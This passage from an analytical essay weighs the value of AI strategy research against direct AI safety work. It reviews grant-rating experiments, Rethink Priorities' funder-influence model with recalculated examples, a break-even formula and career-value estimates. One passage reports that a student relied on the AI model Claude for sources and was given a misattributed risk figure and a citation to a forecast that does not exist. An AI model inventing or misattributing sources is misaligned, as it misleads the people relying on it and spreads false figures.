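A commenter on Sempere's post suggested fitting values to the answers by placing every document on a log scale in the way that minimises the squared errors. Yagudin's four answers show how this differs from averaging the chains. The geometric mean of 400 and 33 is about 115. The least-squares fit is about 62, which is nearer to his direct answer of 33 because the chain that gives 400 combines the errors of three answers. The fit implies that each of his answers is off by a factor of about 1.9. That is a plausible error for a quick judgement, and four such errors together account for the gap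 between 33 and 400.

A model like this can estimate how erratic each rater is, separately from how much the raters disagree, but it can't establish whether Moorhouse's range or Leech's is closer to the truth. Another commenter suggested rescaling the scores so that each rater had the same weight. This would stop Leech's very wide range from dominating the combined result, but it would also discard the raters' opinions about how much better the best work is, which a funder would most like to know.

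### Nine grants, including two for strategy work

Sempere's second experiment, *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), appeared a few weeks before Moss's posts. He mainly improved how he asked the questions, specifying that raters should estimate each grant's counterfactual value with hindsight. A grant to a good project therefore got little credit if the project would have found the money elsewhere. Leech, Yagudin, Gooen and Sevilla took part again, along with Daniel Filan and one anonymous rater.

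The nine grants were all those above $10,000 that Open Philanthropy had made that year to reduce risks from AI. Sempere used the categories in the table for part of the exercise.

| Grant | Amount | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford University, global politics of AI | $429,770 | AI governance |
| AI Impacts, general support | $100,000 | Seeking clarity |
| Wilson Center, AI policy seminars | $400,000 | Seeking influence |
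| Open Phil AI Fellowship | $1,135,000 | Seeking influence |
| UC Berkeley, AI safety research | $1,145,000 | Seeking influence |
| Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, scholarships | about $159,000 | Abstract alignment research |
| MIRI, AI safety retraining | $150,000 | Abstract alignment research |
| Ought, general support | $525,000 | Alignment research on present-day methods |
| Stanford University, machine learning security | $100,000 | Alignment research on present-day methods |

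The grants to Oxford and AI Impacts come closest to strategy research. According to Good Ventures, which funded the Oxford work, Allan Dafoe led it at the Future of Humanity Institute. His group became known as GovAI. AI Impacts studies how AI will develop. The scholarship money most clearly supports technical work, as Open Philanthropy described it as part of an effort to grow the field of technical AI safety.

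Each rater spent two to three hours on the following steps:

1. They compared pairs of grants in the app, this time giving ranges such as "1 to 10" in place of single numbers.
2. They compared the grants within each category, and then compared the categories with a year of Paul Christiano's work.
3. They looked at both sets of results and gave a best guess.
4. About a month later they discussed their disagreements for an hour, and then divided roughly 100 points among the nine grants.

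Not everyone did everything. One rater skipped the comparison by category, and another read notes of the discussion instead of attending.

The first two steps went badly. In 19 of 45 cases, the same rater's two 90% ranges for the same grant didn't overlap. One rater's ranges failed to overlap for six of the nine grants, and another's for only one.

One rater's pairwise answers suggest how this can happen. The rater valued the Oxford grant at 100 to 1,000 times the grant to Ought, because "GovAI is doing cool stuff, Ought not so much". The same person valued AI Impacts at 50 to 200 times Ought, and Oxford at 20 to 100 times AI Impacts. At the middle of each range on a log scale, the direct comparison makes Oxford about 300 times as valuable as Ought, while multiplying the two comparisons that involve AI Impacts makes it about 4,500 times as valuable. Either way, the rater preferred both strategy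 grants to this technical one by a huge margin and gave very little reasoning for it.

Best guesses before the discussion were easier to interpret. Many raters gave most of the value to a single grant and almost none to several others. One of them gave 71% of the total value to the Oxford grant, a strategy grant, and 21% to the scholarships, the best technical grant, a ratio of about 3.3. Sempere had asked about value rather than cost-effectiveness because anyone can divide by the cost afterwards. The Oxford grant cost about 2.7 times as much as the scholarships, so the ratio of value per dollar was only about 1.2. That difference is too small to be meaningful, because the same people's estimates shifted by much more between methods.

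After the discussion, the six raters gave new ranges for the Oxford grant, on a scale where all nine grants should add up to about 100. Sorted by their lower ends, the ranges were −16 to 54, 0.1 to 1,000, 20 to 180, 23 to 233, 41 to 124 and 48 to 90. One rater thought the grant might have done harm, but four of the six put their whole range at 20 or above. An even split would have given each grant about 11 points, and the Oxford grant had received about a tenth of the money, so most of the raters seem to have thought this strategy work was better than the average grant of its year, even per dollar. Sempere described the final estimates as mostly in agreement because the ranges overlap, but that is weak evidence of agreement, since a range of 0.1 to 1,000 overlaps with nearly any other.

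How strongly the raters' agreement suggests accuracy depends on why they agreed. They may have learned relevant facts from each other, deferred to whoever knew a grant best, or felt social pressure. Sempere took the agreement as a weak sign of accuracy and suggested checking it against a separate group. He had given the raters a briefing that contained some of his own opinions of the grants. He wasn't very worried about this, reasoning that being drawn towards an accurate opinion does no harm. A reader objected that he would naturally think his own opinions accurate.

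For important decisions, Sempere recommended tracing how a project would lead to its effects, and he did a quick version for GovAI. He assumed a 12% chance of human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that it would then be built in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would in that case build it. He also assumed that GovAI's efforts would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. Multiplying the three probabilities by that 5-point increase gives a reduction in existential risk of 0.16 percentage points. His published figure of 0.081 is half that, apparently because he also multiplied by the original 50%. He then replaced the numbers with ranges and reported 0.52 points, although the product of the ranges he gave averages only about 0.06.

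Even the lowest of these would make GovAI a huge bargain at the price Sempere cites, $100 million to $1 billion for each 0.01 points of risk. The weak part of the calculation is the five-point improvement. Sempere chose that figure mainly because Dafoe had gone on to lead long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind, and could imagine a better estimate being anywhere from under half a point to more than five. One reader thought the calculation missed GovAI's main contribution, bringing people into the field. Sempere didn't do the same calculation for any of the technical grants, so it can't be used to rank strategy against technical work. But it does make its most important guess visible, unlike a rating of "71%".

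### From finished work to the next researcher

A list of well-known documents is a poor guide to what another strategy researcher is likely to produce, which is what a funder needs to know. Suppose a new researcher has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing something 100 times as valuable as the Goodhart paper, and will otherwise write something a tenth as valuable. The expected value is about 0.2 Goodhart papers. If the rare success is worth 10,000 Goodhart papers instead, the expected value is about 10, or 50 times as much. The raters in the document experiment disagreed by far more than that about how valuable the documents were, and none of them estimated the chance of a success.

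The grant experiment is better in this respect because it covered every sizeable AI grant that one funder made in one year, including those that raters thought nearly worthless. The average value of those grants is a fairer starting point for estimating the value of the next grant than the value of the best one. But the field was much smaller then, and the average includes the founding of Dafoe's group, which can't be repeated.

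People who value researchers directly run into the same difficulty. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports answers from 50 people with experience in AI alignment, who valued various goods in units of one extra technical researcher graduating from a training programme like MATS. The question specified a graduate "at the center, not the margin". The median respondent thought such a graduate was as valuable as $125,000 in the hands of a good grantmaker. A commenter pointed out that even $100,000 was four to five times what it cost MATS to take one more person. Another replied that the marginal graduate is worse than the median one, and that applicants have often spent dozens or hundreds of hours preparing, which somebody has to pay for.

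The first commenter accepted that a strict ranking of applicants might put the marginal graduate below 80% of the central one, which would cut the multiple to three or four. But MATS mentors choose people by their own criteria and rarely compete for the same applicants, and one more place sometimes lets the programme take on a mentor it would otherwise turn away. It is unclear whether strategy groups work like this. A new researcher who brings a new line of work could add as much as an existing one, but one who joins a crowded project probably adds less.

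Ratings would be a better guide to future work if people made predictions before the work began. One reader of the grant experiment proposed asking grantmakers to state, before they award a grant, the range of values they expect to assign to it afterwards. Doing this for a year's worth of strategy and technical projects would show how often raters judge each kind successful, and whether anyone can predict which projects they will judge successful.

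## A model that follows research to the money it moves

Sempere's raters often didn't know whether a funder had changed course because of a report, so they had little basis for judging the report's counterfactual value. *A model estimating the value of research influencing funders*, which Rethink Priorities published in 2023, includes an explicit input for the chance that research changes a funder's course.

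Rethink Priorities worked through two examples in global health and two in animal welfare, but none on AI. The model is still useful for thinking about AI strategy because its assumptions are explicit numbers, so readers can see which ones determine the answer. Readers can also check the published results, several of which contain mistakes.

### The inputs and the formula

The model's main output is the cost of averting one DALY, or saving roughly a year of healthy life, through research.

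The user supplies these inputs:

- **Finding a funder.** This is the chance that the researchers find a funder of the stated size to work with. It is 100% for an existing client, and lower for very large funders because there are fewer of them.
- **Reaching a conclusion that calls for change.** Some projects find that the funder should carry on as before.
- **The funder acting on it.** This depends on the funder's beliefs and on how clearly the report says what to do.
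- **Influenceable money.** The user enters the funder's yearly spending and the share open to influence, which is 100% if the user already knows the budget of the particular programme under review.
- **Present and target cost-effectiveness.** These are the dollars per DALY of what the funder supports now and of what the research recommends.
- **Being right about the direction.** The recommended programme might turn out to be worse than the present one.
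- **Counterfactual years.** Rethink Priorities thinks these could range from less than half a year to five years or more.
- **Project cost.** This is the staff time spent on the research and on finding the funder, at $181,000 per person per year. That figure includes benefits and other costs of employment.

The steps in the appendix combine into one formula:

DALYs averted = budget × share influenceable × P(find) × P(conclude) × P(act) × (1/target cost − 1/present cost) × (2d − 1) × years

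The research's cost per DALY is the project cost divided by the DALYs averted. In the formula, d is the probability that a recommendation is right about the direction. If a right recommendation produces a gain of G and a wrong one produces an equal loss, the expected gain is (2d − 1)G. When d is 99%, the expected gain is 98% of G.

The cost-effectiveness term equals the effectiveness ratio minus 1, divided by the present cost per DALY. Working in DALYs makes it easier to compare research for different funders, because a dollar "left in its present use" does very different amounts of good at different foundations.

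### From $20,000 to $250 per DALY

In the first health example, a funder spends $1 million a year, all of which could be influenced, on programmes that avert a DALY for $20,000. The researchers hope to move the money to a programme that averts one for $250. They have a 90% chance of producing a report that calls for the change, and the funder has a 30% chance of acting on it if they do, so the overall chance is 27%. They claim one counterfactual year and are 99% sure of the direction. Finding the funder takes a quarter of a staff-year, and the project then takes 2.5 full-time staff eight weeks.

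The calculation goes as follows:

1. A 27% chance of moving $1 million is worth $270,000 in expectation.
2. That money would avert 13.5 DALYs at $20,000 each, or 1,080 at $250 each. Rethink Priorities gives about 13 and 1,026, which are both 5% lower. The results therefore include a 95% chance of finding the funder, which is missing from the example's list of inputs. With it, the expected money moved is $256,500.
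3. The difference between 1,026 and 13 is 1,013 DALYs. Multiplying by 0.98 for the chance of being wrong leaves 993. Rethink Priorities gives 1,004.
4. Eight weeks of work by 2.5 people is 0.385 staff-years. Adding the 0.25 spent on the search makes 0.635, which costs $114,865 at $181,000 a year. Rethink Priorities gives about $88,000.
5. The published result is about $89 per DALY. With the stated staffing it is about $116, or $114 if one keeps the published 1,004 DALYs.

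The wrong project cost is the most serious of these mistakes. Rethink Priorities gives $115,000 for identical staffing in its other health example, so the formula seems correct. A search that took a tenth of a staff-year would give a project cost of $88,000, so the published text may mix results from two versions of the spreadsheet.

Rethink Priorities also misdescribes its result when it writes that "if the funder updates", the funder's money goes from averting 13 DALYs to averting 1,026. Those figures already include the 26% chance that everything works. A funder that moved $1 million would go from averting 50 DALYs to 4,000. About three times in four, the researchers would spend their $115,000 without changing anything.

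The same checks on the other two spreadsheet examples give mixed results.

| Move, in dollars per DALY | $20,000 to $250 | $1,000 to $100 | $1.50 to $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Global health | Global health | Animal welfare |
| Published project cost | $88,000 | $115,000 | $95,000 |
| Recalculated project cost | $114,865 | $114,865 | $188,542 |
| Published DALYs averted | 1,004 | 2,262 | 446,000 |
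| Recalculated DALYs averted | 993 | 2,262 | 445,500 |
| Published cost per DALY | $89 | $50 | $0.21 |
| Recalculated cost per DALY | $116 | $51 | $0.42 |

In the animal welfare column, Rethink Priorities lists a 45% chance of an update, but the two probabilities it gives, 30% and 99%, multiply to 29.7%. The published DALYs match 29.7%, so the 45% is only a misprint. The cost is a bigger problem, because 2.5 people working for five months would cost about twice the published $95,000. The example also describes the staffing as "2.5 FTE staff years per project". If that is literally correct, the project would cost $452,500, or just over $1 per DALY, and the research would do no more good per dollar than the programme it recommends.

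Rethink Priorities ran its remaining example, also on animal welfare, through an online tool that takes ranges as inputs. A funder with $3–7 million a year moves from work that averts a DALY for $2 to work that averts one for $1, and the research averts about 6,100 DALYs per $1,000. Using the midpoints of the ranges gives about 7,200, so the published result is at least plausible. Rethink Priorities used DALYs for animals for convenience, and said it was not claiming that animal work is necessarily more cost-effective. The costs per DALY in these examples therefore can't be used to compare animal research with health research.

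### Which inputs decide the answer

The table below changes one input at a time in the $20,000-to-$250 example, starting from the corrected result.

| Change | Cost per DALY |
|---|---|
| None | $116 |
| The funder has a 10% chance of acting, not 30% | $347 |
| Half a counterfactual year, not one | $231 |
| Two counterfactual years | $58 |
| A budget of $10 million, not $1 million | $12 |
| The target programme costs $100 per DALY, not $250 | $46 |
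| The funder's present programme costs $2,000 per DALY, not $20,000 | $131 |
| The funder is already a client, so there is no search | $67 |

The size of the budget matters most here because budgets vary so much, while a report costs about the same whether its reader controls $1 million or $10 million. The quality of the recommended programme also matters a great deal, but the quality of the present programme hardly matters once it is poor. Making the present programme ten times better raises the research's cost per DALY by only 13%, because a programme at $20,000 per DALY was already achieving almost nothing.

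This is why moving money from the $1,000 programme to the $100 one does more good per dollar than moving it from the $20,000 programme to the $250 one, even though the effectiveness ratio is 10 rather than 80. Each dollar moved to the $100 programme averts an extra 0.009 DALYs, compared with 0.004 for the $250 one. A large ratio may only mean that the original programme averted very few DALYs per dollar.

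The last row of the table shows the value of already having a client. The researchers spend about $70,000 instead of $115,000 and don't risk finding nobody to advise. A second report for the same funder can therefore be better value than the first, as long as there is still something useful to tell them. According to Rethink Priorities (2023), Open Philanthropy and GiveWell had commissioned more than 40 global health reports from it. But clients like these are unlikely to be spending $20,000 to avert a DALY.

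### Can research beat the best charities?

One of Rethink Priorities' two main conclusions from the model is that research can sometimes be at least as cost-effective as funding a highly effective charity directly, even if it speeds up a change by a year or less. It cites its two health examples, which both fall within GiveWell's range of $50 to $100 per DALY for recommended charities.

After the correction, the move to the $250 programme costs $116 per DALY, a little worse than the top of GiveWell's range, while the move to the $100 programme costs $51 and rivals GiveWell's best. With half a counterfactual year instead of a full one, the figures are $231 and $102, so neither example supports the "or less" in the conclusion. A funder with a larger budget would easily make up the difference. I don't think the correction matters much for the general claim, because the 30% chance that the funder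 acts is a guess, and the result would change more than the correction changed it if the true figure were 20% or 40%.

The alternative use of the money makes a much bigger difference. At the corrected cost, each dollar spent on the $20,000-to-$250 project does as much good as about $173 left with the funder, so commissioning the report would be an excellent decision for the funder. But a donor who could give to a GiveWell charity would do between 16% and 130% more good that way. The appendix on the value of information uses the funder's point of view, since it compares the cost of a search with the extra DALYs valued at what the funder pays for them now. A donor choosing between strategy research and direct AI safety work is in the same position as the donor with the GiveWell option, and has to compare the research with the best alternative use of their own money.

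### Weak funders and strong funders

The other conclusion is that persuading a less cost-effective funder to support moderately cost-effective work can be as good as, or better than, working with a funder that is already highly cost-effective. Rethink Priorities illustrates this with two animal welfare funders. Moving one from $20 to $10 per DALY costs $1.64 in research per DALY averted, while moving the other from $6 to $5 costs $2.46. The arithmetic is right, since each $100 moved averts five more DALYs at the weaker funder and 3.3 more at the stronger one.

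But the comparison gives the weaker funder a much larger relative improvement. If the stronger funder could also halve its costs, from $6 to $3 per DALY, it would avert 16.7 more DALYs per $100, over three times the gain from the weaker one. A health funder already at $100 per DALY would only have to reach about $72 to match the gain per dollar from moving another funder from $20,000 to $250. So the conclusion depends on strong funders having little room to improve. That may often be true, because better grants are harder to improve on. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the model instead treats the chance of finding an improvement as independent of how good the present grants are.

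A poor portfolio is easy to improve on, but a funder that has tolerated one may not be very interested in evidence. The model's inputs reflect this to some extent. For the health funder, the chance of finding something better is 90% and the chance of the funder acting on it is 30%. In the animal welfare example, they are 30% and 99%. The overall chance that research finds something better and the funder acts on it is therefore nearly equal in these examples, at 27% and 29.7%.

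Weak funders may also be restricted in what they can support. Rethink Priorities mentions hypothetical funders of HIV or hypertension work as candidates, and a reader pointed out that a government agency may have a legal duty to stick to its theme. Researchers can still help a funder restricted to hypertension choose the best programme in that area, but not the best in global health.

### What the model leaves out

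Rethink Priorities acknowledges that much of this is guesswork. It says the chance that a funder acts and the number of counterfactual years are especially important and hard to estimate. It advises against relying on what a funder says it would have done without the research, even if the funder is sincere. Many changes might have happened within a year or two anyway, while a few might not have happened for 10 or 20 years. If nine projects in ten bring a change forward by one year and the tenth by 15 years, the average is 2.4 years. Assuming the typical figure of one year would then undervalue the research by more than half.

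Uncertainty about the target programme's cost-effectiveness has a similar effect. If averting a DALY costs either $100 or $400, with equal probability, the average cost is $250. But a dollar averts 0.01 DALYs in one case and 0.0025 in the other, for an average of 0.00625 rather than the 0.004 that a cost of $250 implies. With these odds, the corrected $116 per DALY would fall to about $74. This is a good reason to prefer the online tool, which draws each input at random from a range, to the spreadsheet, which uses a single number for each, although someone still has to choose the ranges.

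The model also assumes that switching programmes costs nothing. In fact, the funder may have to make exit grants, replace staff, or help set up an organisation to run the new programme. If the new programme is r times as cost-effective as the old one, switching costs cancel the gain on a year's spending when they reach 1 − 1/r of that spending. That share is nearly 99% when r is 80, so the costs hardly matter, but it is only a third when r is 1.5, as in the move from $1.50 to $1. The funder would have paid some of these costs later anyway, when it eventually switched without the research, but switching sooner can be more expensive.

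Each calculation covers a single funder and assumes that other funders carry on as before. Rethink Priorities says this assumption is false. Suppose a report persuades one funder to move $1 million from programme X to programme Y, and a second funder notices the gap and moves $600,000 from Y to X. The net change is $400,000, but the model counts the full $1 million. The model can also undercount the change if a second funder reads the same report and follows the first.

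The model also omits several other things that could matter in particular cases. It assumes that funders spend their money now, although investing it and giving later might be better. It ignores moral uncertainty and risk aversion, and treats a certain benefit the same as a long shot with the same expected value. It also leaves out the diminishing returns that Rethink Priorities expects. Because there may be only a few good projects for any one funder, Rethink Priorities suggests looking at the total DALYs a team could avert in a year as well as the cost per DALY.

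The omission most relevant to strategy work is that the model suits only research that compares the cost-effectiveness of interventions. Much of what Rethink Priorities does is different, such as asking how neglected fungal disease is or what discount rate to use. It proposes three ways round the problem:

- Assume that all the other research is worth nothing, and add its cost to the projects that the model can value.
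- Treat a foundational result as something that might shift part of a funder's whole portfolio, and compare the portfolio before and after.
- Count a partial investigation as a step towards a later recommendation, with a lower chance that it leads to any change.

Research can still be cost-effective after the cost of a department's other work is included. *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (Davis, kierangreig and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Rethink Priorities' global health department would spend $1,035,000 in 2025, excluding core operations. Four or five projects like the move from $1,000 to $100 per DALY would cost about half of that and avert around 10,000 DALYs. The department would then match a charity at $100 per DALY even if the rest of its work achieved nothing. This assumes that the guessed uptake is right for all of those projects.

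### Later versions and uses

In November 2023, Rethink Priorities released the model as the research module of its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model. The newer version generates 150,000 random combinations of inputs and simulates at random whether events such as the adoption of a recommendation occur, so users can see how often a project achieves nothing as well as its average value. It treats money spent on research as money that could have funded the interventions themselves, which is closer to a donor's real choice.

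Rethink Priorities found that much of the expected value, even for straightforward research projects, came from unlikely combinations of extreme inputs. A project might be hugely valuable in the few cases where the budget is large, the improvement is big and the funder would otherwise have taken many years to find it. The average is therefore very sensitive to the upper limits a user sets. The model's inputs are also independent of each other, so if funders with large budgets tend to be less willing to change, the most valuable combinations will be rarer than the model implies.

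GiveWell uses similar estimates to help decide which trials to fund. According to *Valuing Information as a Philanthropic Funder* (Brown, Salisbury and Ball, 2025), it directs around $10 million a year to new randomised trials, some of which have affected tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars. It also makes pilot grants to learn whether a promising programme or organisation deserves more money. GiveWell is in a much better position than an outside research group to estimate the model's inputs, because it doesn't have to search for a funder and can ask itself in advance which results would change its mind.

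Rethink Priorities says in a fundraising appeal that its research led one major foundation to move $8 million to a more cost-effective lead intervention. That is eight times the budget in Rethink Priorities' health examples. Converting the move into DALYs would require knowing how cost-effective the old and new programmes were and how soon the foundation would have moved the money anyway. A fair estimate for the whole organisation would also have to include the cost of reports that changed nothing.

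Rethink Priorities hasn't yet replaced its guesses with a full record of this kind. Davis and colleagues reported mainly on the organisation's work in 2025, including 180 research outputs, and its immediate effects. They planned to present results in 2026 from a new system that tracks later effects. They also wrote that the year had reminded them that "even rigorous research has limited influence without strategic outreach and the right partnerships." The model's examples include time for finding a funder but not for following up afterwards, unless the project cost already covers it. If persuading a funder to act takes as much staff time as writing the report, the estimated cost rises from $116 to about $186 per DALY.

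In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a fund that pools donations and uses its own prioritisation research to divide them among other funds in global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. The people who do the research also decide where this money goes, so the research is almost certain to be used. It is harder to estimate where the donors would have given otherwise. If a donor switches from the Long-Term Future Fund to the new fund, which then sends part of the donation back there, the switch redirects much less money than the full donation.

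### Applying the model to AI strategy

For AI strategy, the hardest inputs to estimate are the present and target cost-effectiveness. A health funder can look up trials of malaria nets and blood pressure drugs and express the results of both in DALYs. A funder choosing between technical research on controlling AI systems and advocacy for AI regulation has no accepted estimate of what $1 million achieves in either. Without those two numbers, the funder can use the rest of the formula only to estimate how much money the research is likely to move.

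Rethink Priorities' experience shows how difficult it would be to use DALYs. The research module of the cross-cause model covers global health and animal welfare but not existential risk. Another part of the model estimates the value of work to reduce existential risk, using future years of life. Those estimates depend mainly on how long humanity's descendants survive and how fast they spread through space. When the model allows for a long future and runs 150,000 simulations, the expected value of the same project switches between positive and negative from one run to the next. It stabilizes only after billions of simulations.

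People also disagree about the scale of the answer. One reader thought the default settings would make the model undervalue long-term work by a factor of more than 10²⁰, relative to the short-term effects it counts for other causes. A member of the team agreed that the model underestimates the value of the far future, but replied that users could change many of the settings. Another reader objected that such large values require the risk of extinction to stay extremely low for a very long time. Nobody can use a unit like this to decide whether a $200,000 strategy project is worth its cost.

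Some of the problem disappears when two programmes reduce the same risk. If one lowers the chance of extinction by two in a million for every $1 million, and the other by one in a million, the effectiveness ratio is 2 whatever the future is worth. A break-even rule for AI safety money can therefore use the ratio and avoid DALYs. But macrostrategy research often recommends working on a different outcome, such as preventing a human takeover instead of an AI one, or improving a future in which humanity survives. Comparing these outcomes requires judging how good or bad each would be.

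Later work by Rethink Priorities suggests that such comparisons are possible, but not that they are widely accepted. Rethink Priorities says its model for the 2026 fund rates other funds by the marginal cost-effectiveness of the work they support, including work on global catastrophic risks. The results depend on assumptions about moral weights, discounting of the future and attitudes to risk. The fund covers only funds for which Rethink Priorities could obtain or model cost-effectiveness data, so a promising fund without usable data would receive nothing.

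The chance of being wrong about the direction also matters far more for AI strategy. In the health examples it reduces the value of the research by only 2%, because the researchers are 99% sure. Few people could be so confident that a particular shift in AI strategy would help. If they are 75% sure, half of the gain remains, and if they are 60% sure, a fifth remains. At 50% the research is worth nothing, and below that it does harm, which grows with the funder's budget and its willingness to follow the advice. Raising uptake from 30% to 60% doubles the value of good advice, but adds no value if the researchers are no better than chance at telling which option is best.

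Switching costs and the option of investing the money seem less important by comparison. Assuming a single funder could be quite misleading, because a handful of grantmakers support much of this work and read the same reports. One persuasive report might change several grantmakers' decisions at once, so treating them separately would undervalue it, though the report might also lead them all to make the same mistake.

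Finally, a lot of strategy research is foundational, and Rethink Priorities itself described the value of its worldview research in 2023 as "high but diffuse and indirect". The best way to use the model here is probably to compare whole portfolios, as Rethink Priorities suggests. A report with a 5% chance of persuading a funder to reallocate a fifth of a $100 million budget would move $1 million in expectation, about four times as much as the health example. It could cost several times as much to produce and still look attractive on that basis. Whether it was worth funding would depend on how much better the new portfolio was than the old one.

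## When a dollar of strategy research beats a dollar of direct AI safety work

A donor choosing between strategy research and direct AI safety work often doesn't need the DALY figures in *A model estimating the value of research influencing funders*. If the research only redirects money that would otherwise pay for direct work, the donor doesn't need to know how much good either use of the money does in absolute terms.

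### The break-even rule

Let v be the good that an average dollar of present direct work does. A research project costs C, and the same sum spent on direct work would do C × v of good. With influenceable money M, uptake u, counterfactual years t and effectiveness ratio r, the expected gain from the project is

M × u × t × (r − 1) × v.

Dividing by C × v gives the return on a research dollar, measured in dollars of present direct work:

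return = M × u × t × (r − 1) ÷ C.

Research is a better use of money than direct work if the return is above 1. The value of direct work, v, has cancelled out, so donors who agree on the other five numbers should make the same choice between the two. This holds even if one donor thinks AI safety spending does a thousand times as much good as bed nets and another thinks it does only slightly more.

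To illustrate the rule with made-up numbers, suppose a $250,000 project could affect $20 million of a funder's yearly grants. It has a 5% chance of changing the funder's mind one year sooner, and the new grants would be 1.5 times as good as the old ones. The project moves $1 million in expectation, and the improvement is worth $500,000 of present direct work, so the return is 2. If the chance of changing the funder's mind is only 1%, the return is 0.4, and the donor would do two and a half times as much good by paying for direct work.

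The table gives the return for other values of uptake and the effectiveness ratio, with the budget, timing and cost unchanged.

| Uptake (u) | r = 1.1 | r = 1.5 | r = 3 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 7.2 |
| 5% | 0.4 | 2 | 8 | 36 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 8 | 32 | 144 |

Doubling the budget or the counterfactual years doubles all the figures in the table, and doubling the cost halves them. At a cost of $320,000, roughly what Forethought spends per full-time position each year, the return of 2 falls to about 1.6.

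People who disagree about r will therefore disagree about nearly every project. If the best use of the money is ten times as good as the present one, this project breaks even if it has about a 1 in 720 chance of persuading the funder. If the best use is only 10% better, the project needs a 1 in 8 chance. Someone who thinks grantmakers already choose about as well as anyone could has good reason to reject most strategy research, even if it is rigorous.

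### When the value of direct work matters after all

If the research brings in money from another cause, the return depends on how valuable direct safety work is relative to that cause. Suppose the project in the example moves money from global health into average AI safety work. If a health dollar does h times as much good as a dollar of direct safety work, each dollar moved adds as much good as 1 − h dollars of direct safety work, and the return is 4 × (1 − h).

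If the Long-Term Future Fund and the Global Development Fund stand in for AI safety and global health, the 2018 leaders' multiple of 33 makes h about 0.03 and the return 3.9. The multiple of three from people working on global health and animal welfare makes the return 2.7. For a donor who thinks health spending does twice as much good as safety spending, the return is −4, so each research dollar does as much harm as four dollars of direct work do good. The return therefore depends heavily on whether AI safety is better than the other cause, but once it is much better, a still higher value makes little difference. If AI safety were a million times as good as global health, the return would rise only from 3.9 to 4.

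Absolute values also matter when research moves money between AI risks with different outcomes, because r then depends on how bad each outcome would be. To count effects that move no money, such as a change in an AI company's plans, a donor first has to decide how many dollars of direct work those effects are worth.

### Estimates of what direct work is worth

Several people have tried to put an absolute value on direct work, usually to help people choose a career. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem 2026) found only one earlier attempt, a 2022 table on the EA Forum that estimates the value of a safety career under different opinions about AI and the future. Its author assumed a probability that alignment researchers would avert a disaster, divided the benefit by the expected number of people in the field, and concluded that a safety career looks tremendously valuable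 unless one holds a fairly specific set of confident beliefs, including that humanity will very probably go extinct soon anyway.

One reader objected that dividing by the number of people gives an average value, not a marginal one, and the author added a correction. Another reader listed macrostrategy among several other careers aimed at the long-term future, and argued that a very high absolute value shouldn't settle the choice in favour of alignment. The author agreed. He had mainly compared alignment with an ordinary academic career, had not tried to compare it with those other careers, and had no idea which were more valuable.

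Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, was choosing between AI safety and starting a company so that he could give the profits away. He wanted a floor for the value of a safety career, so he tried to make cautious assumptions:

- There is a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe.
- A new graduate has 3.6 working years before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives and ends the useful part of the career. Beginners produce less than average, so this counts as about 1.7 years of an average researcher's work.
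- The whole field produces about 15,000 researcher-years, and each doubling of that total cuts the risk by 5%.
- There is a 30% chance that nobody equally good would have filled the post.
- About 90 billion present and future people are at stake, after allowing for other causes of extinction.

By his figures, GiveWell's top charities save a life for about $4,000, and he valued the career at $13.6 million in donations to them. He also discounted those donations because AGI might soon end poverty anyway or kill the people the charities had saved. With this discount, a donor would have to give an average of $5.1 million a year to match the career.

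The stated inputs seem to give only about half of the published total. Adding 1.7 researcher-years to 15,000 is about 0.016% of a doubling, which lowers a 0.75% risk by about 6 in 100 million. Multiplying by 30% and by 90 billion people gives about 1,650 lives, or $6.6 million. The calculator probably used a different value for at least one input.

In May 2026, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out a much larger error. Hazem had attributed the 0.75% to the group, but its published estimate was 25%. He had also cited a January 2026 Samotsvety forecast that didn't exist. Hazem had used the AI model Claude to find sources, and couldn't say where the 0.75% came from. He thought he had probably failed to check it. He left the post up, but now endorses it only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The Samotsvety member thought most of the other inputs were reasonable.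 Replacing 0.75% with 25% multiplies the value of the career by 33, to about $450 million.

*Estimates of the Expected Utility Gain of AI Safety Research*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, measures the benefit of this research in years of life. Its author spent a couple of hours on it and planned low, middle and high estimates, but gave up on the high one, which assumed that everyone lives for 10¹⁰⁰ years.

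| | Low | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Years until extinction, if it happens | 30 | 10 |
| Life-years that extinction would cost | 83 billion | 500 billion |
| Chance that the field's research works | 1% | 50% |
| Cut in the risk if it does | 1 point | 5 points |
| Number of researchers | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Years of research | 20 | 5 |
| Life-years saved per researcher per year | about 40 | 1 million |

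The post counts about 40 life-years as one life and values a life at £2,500 in donations. A year of research is then worth £2,500 on the low estimate and £62.5 million on the middle one, about 25,000 times as much. Most of that difference comes from the assumption about what the field achieves. The low estimate assumes a 1% chance of a one-point cut, an expected cut of 0.01 points, while the middle one assumes a 50% chance of a five-point cut, an expected cut of 2.5 points, which is 250 times as large. The post gives no evidence for either assumption.

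These figures are also averages, because the post divides the field's whole effect by the number of researchers. When a reader asked whether much of the field was really working on product safety, the author replied that some people's work probably did harm, though everyone seemed to disagree about whose. The author added that anyone who thought only 200 of the roughly 2,000 people now in the field were doing worthwhile work could adjust the estimate.

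### Why they don't settle the comparison

Estimates like these help in deciding whether to work on AI safety at all, but help little in choosing between direct work and strategy research. Suppose a year of direct work costs $250,000, the same as the strategy project in the example. On the LessWrong post's middle estimate, that year is worth £62.5 million in donations, and the strategy project, with its return of 2, is worth £125 million. On the low estimate, the figures are £2,500 and £5,000. The strategy project is worth twice as much in both cases, but if only 1% of such projects changed a funder's mind, direct work would be worth more in both.

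The median leader in 2018 valued a strategy researcher at $1.43 million and Hazem valued a safety career at $13.6 million, but these figures are in different units. The leaders were asked what Open Philanthropy should pay, while Hazem counted donations to GiveWell's charities. If Open Philanthropy's money would otherwise have gone to the Long-Term Future Fund, the leaders' own multiple of 33 makes the strategy researcher worth about $47 million in Hazem's units. Even the converted figure wouldn't show that strategy research is more valuable, because the leaders and Hazem made very different assumptions about AI.

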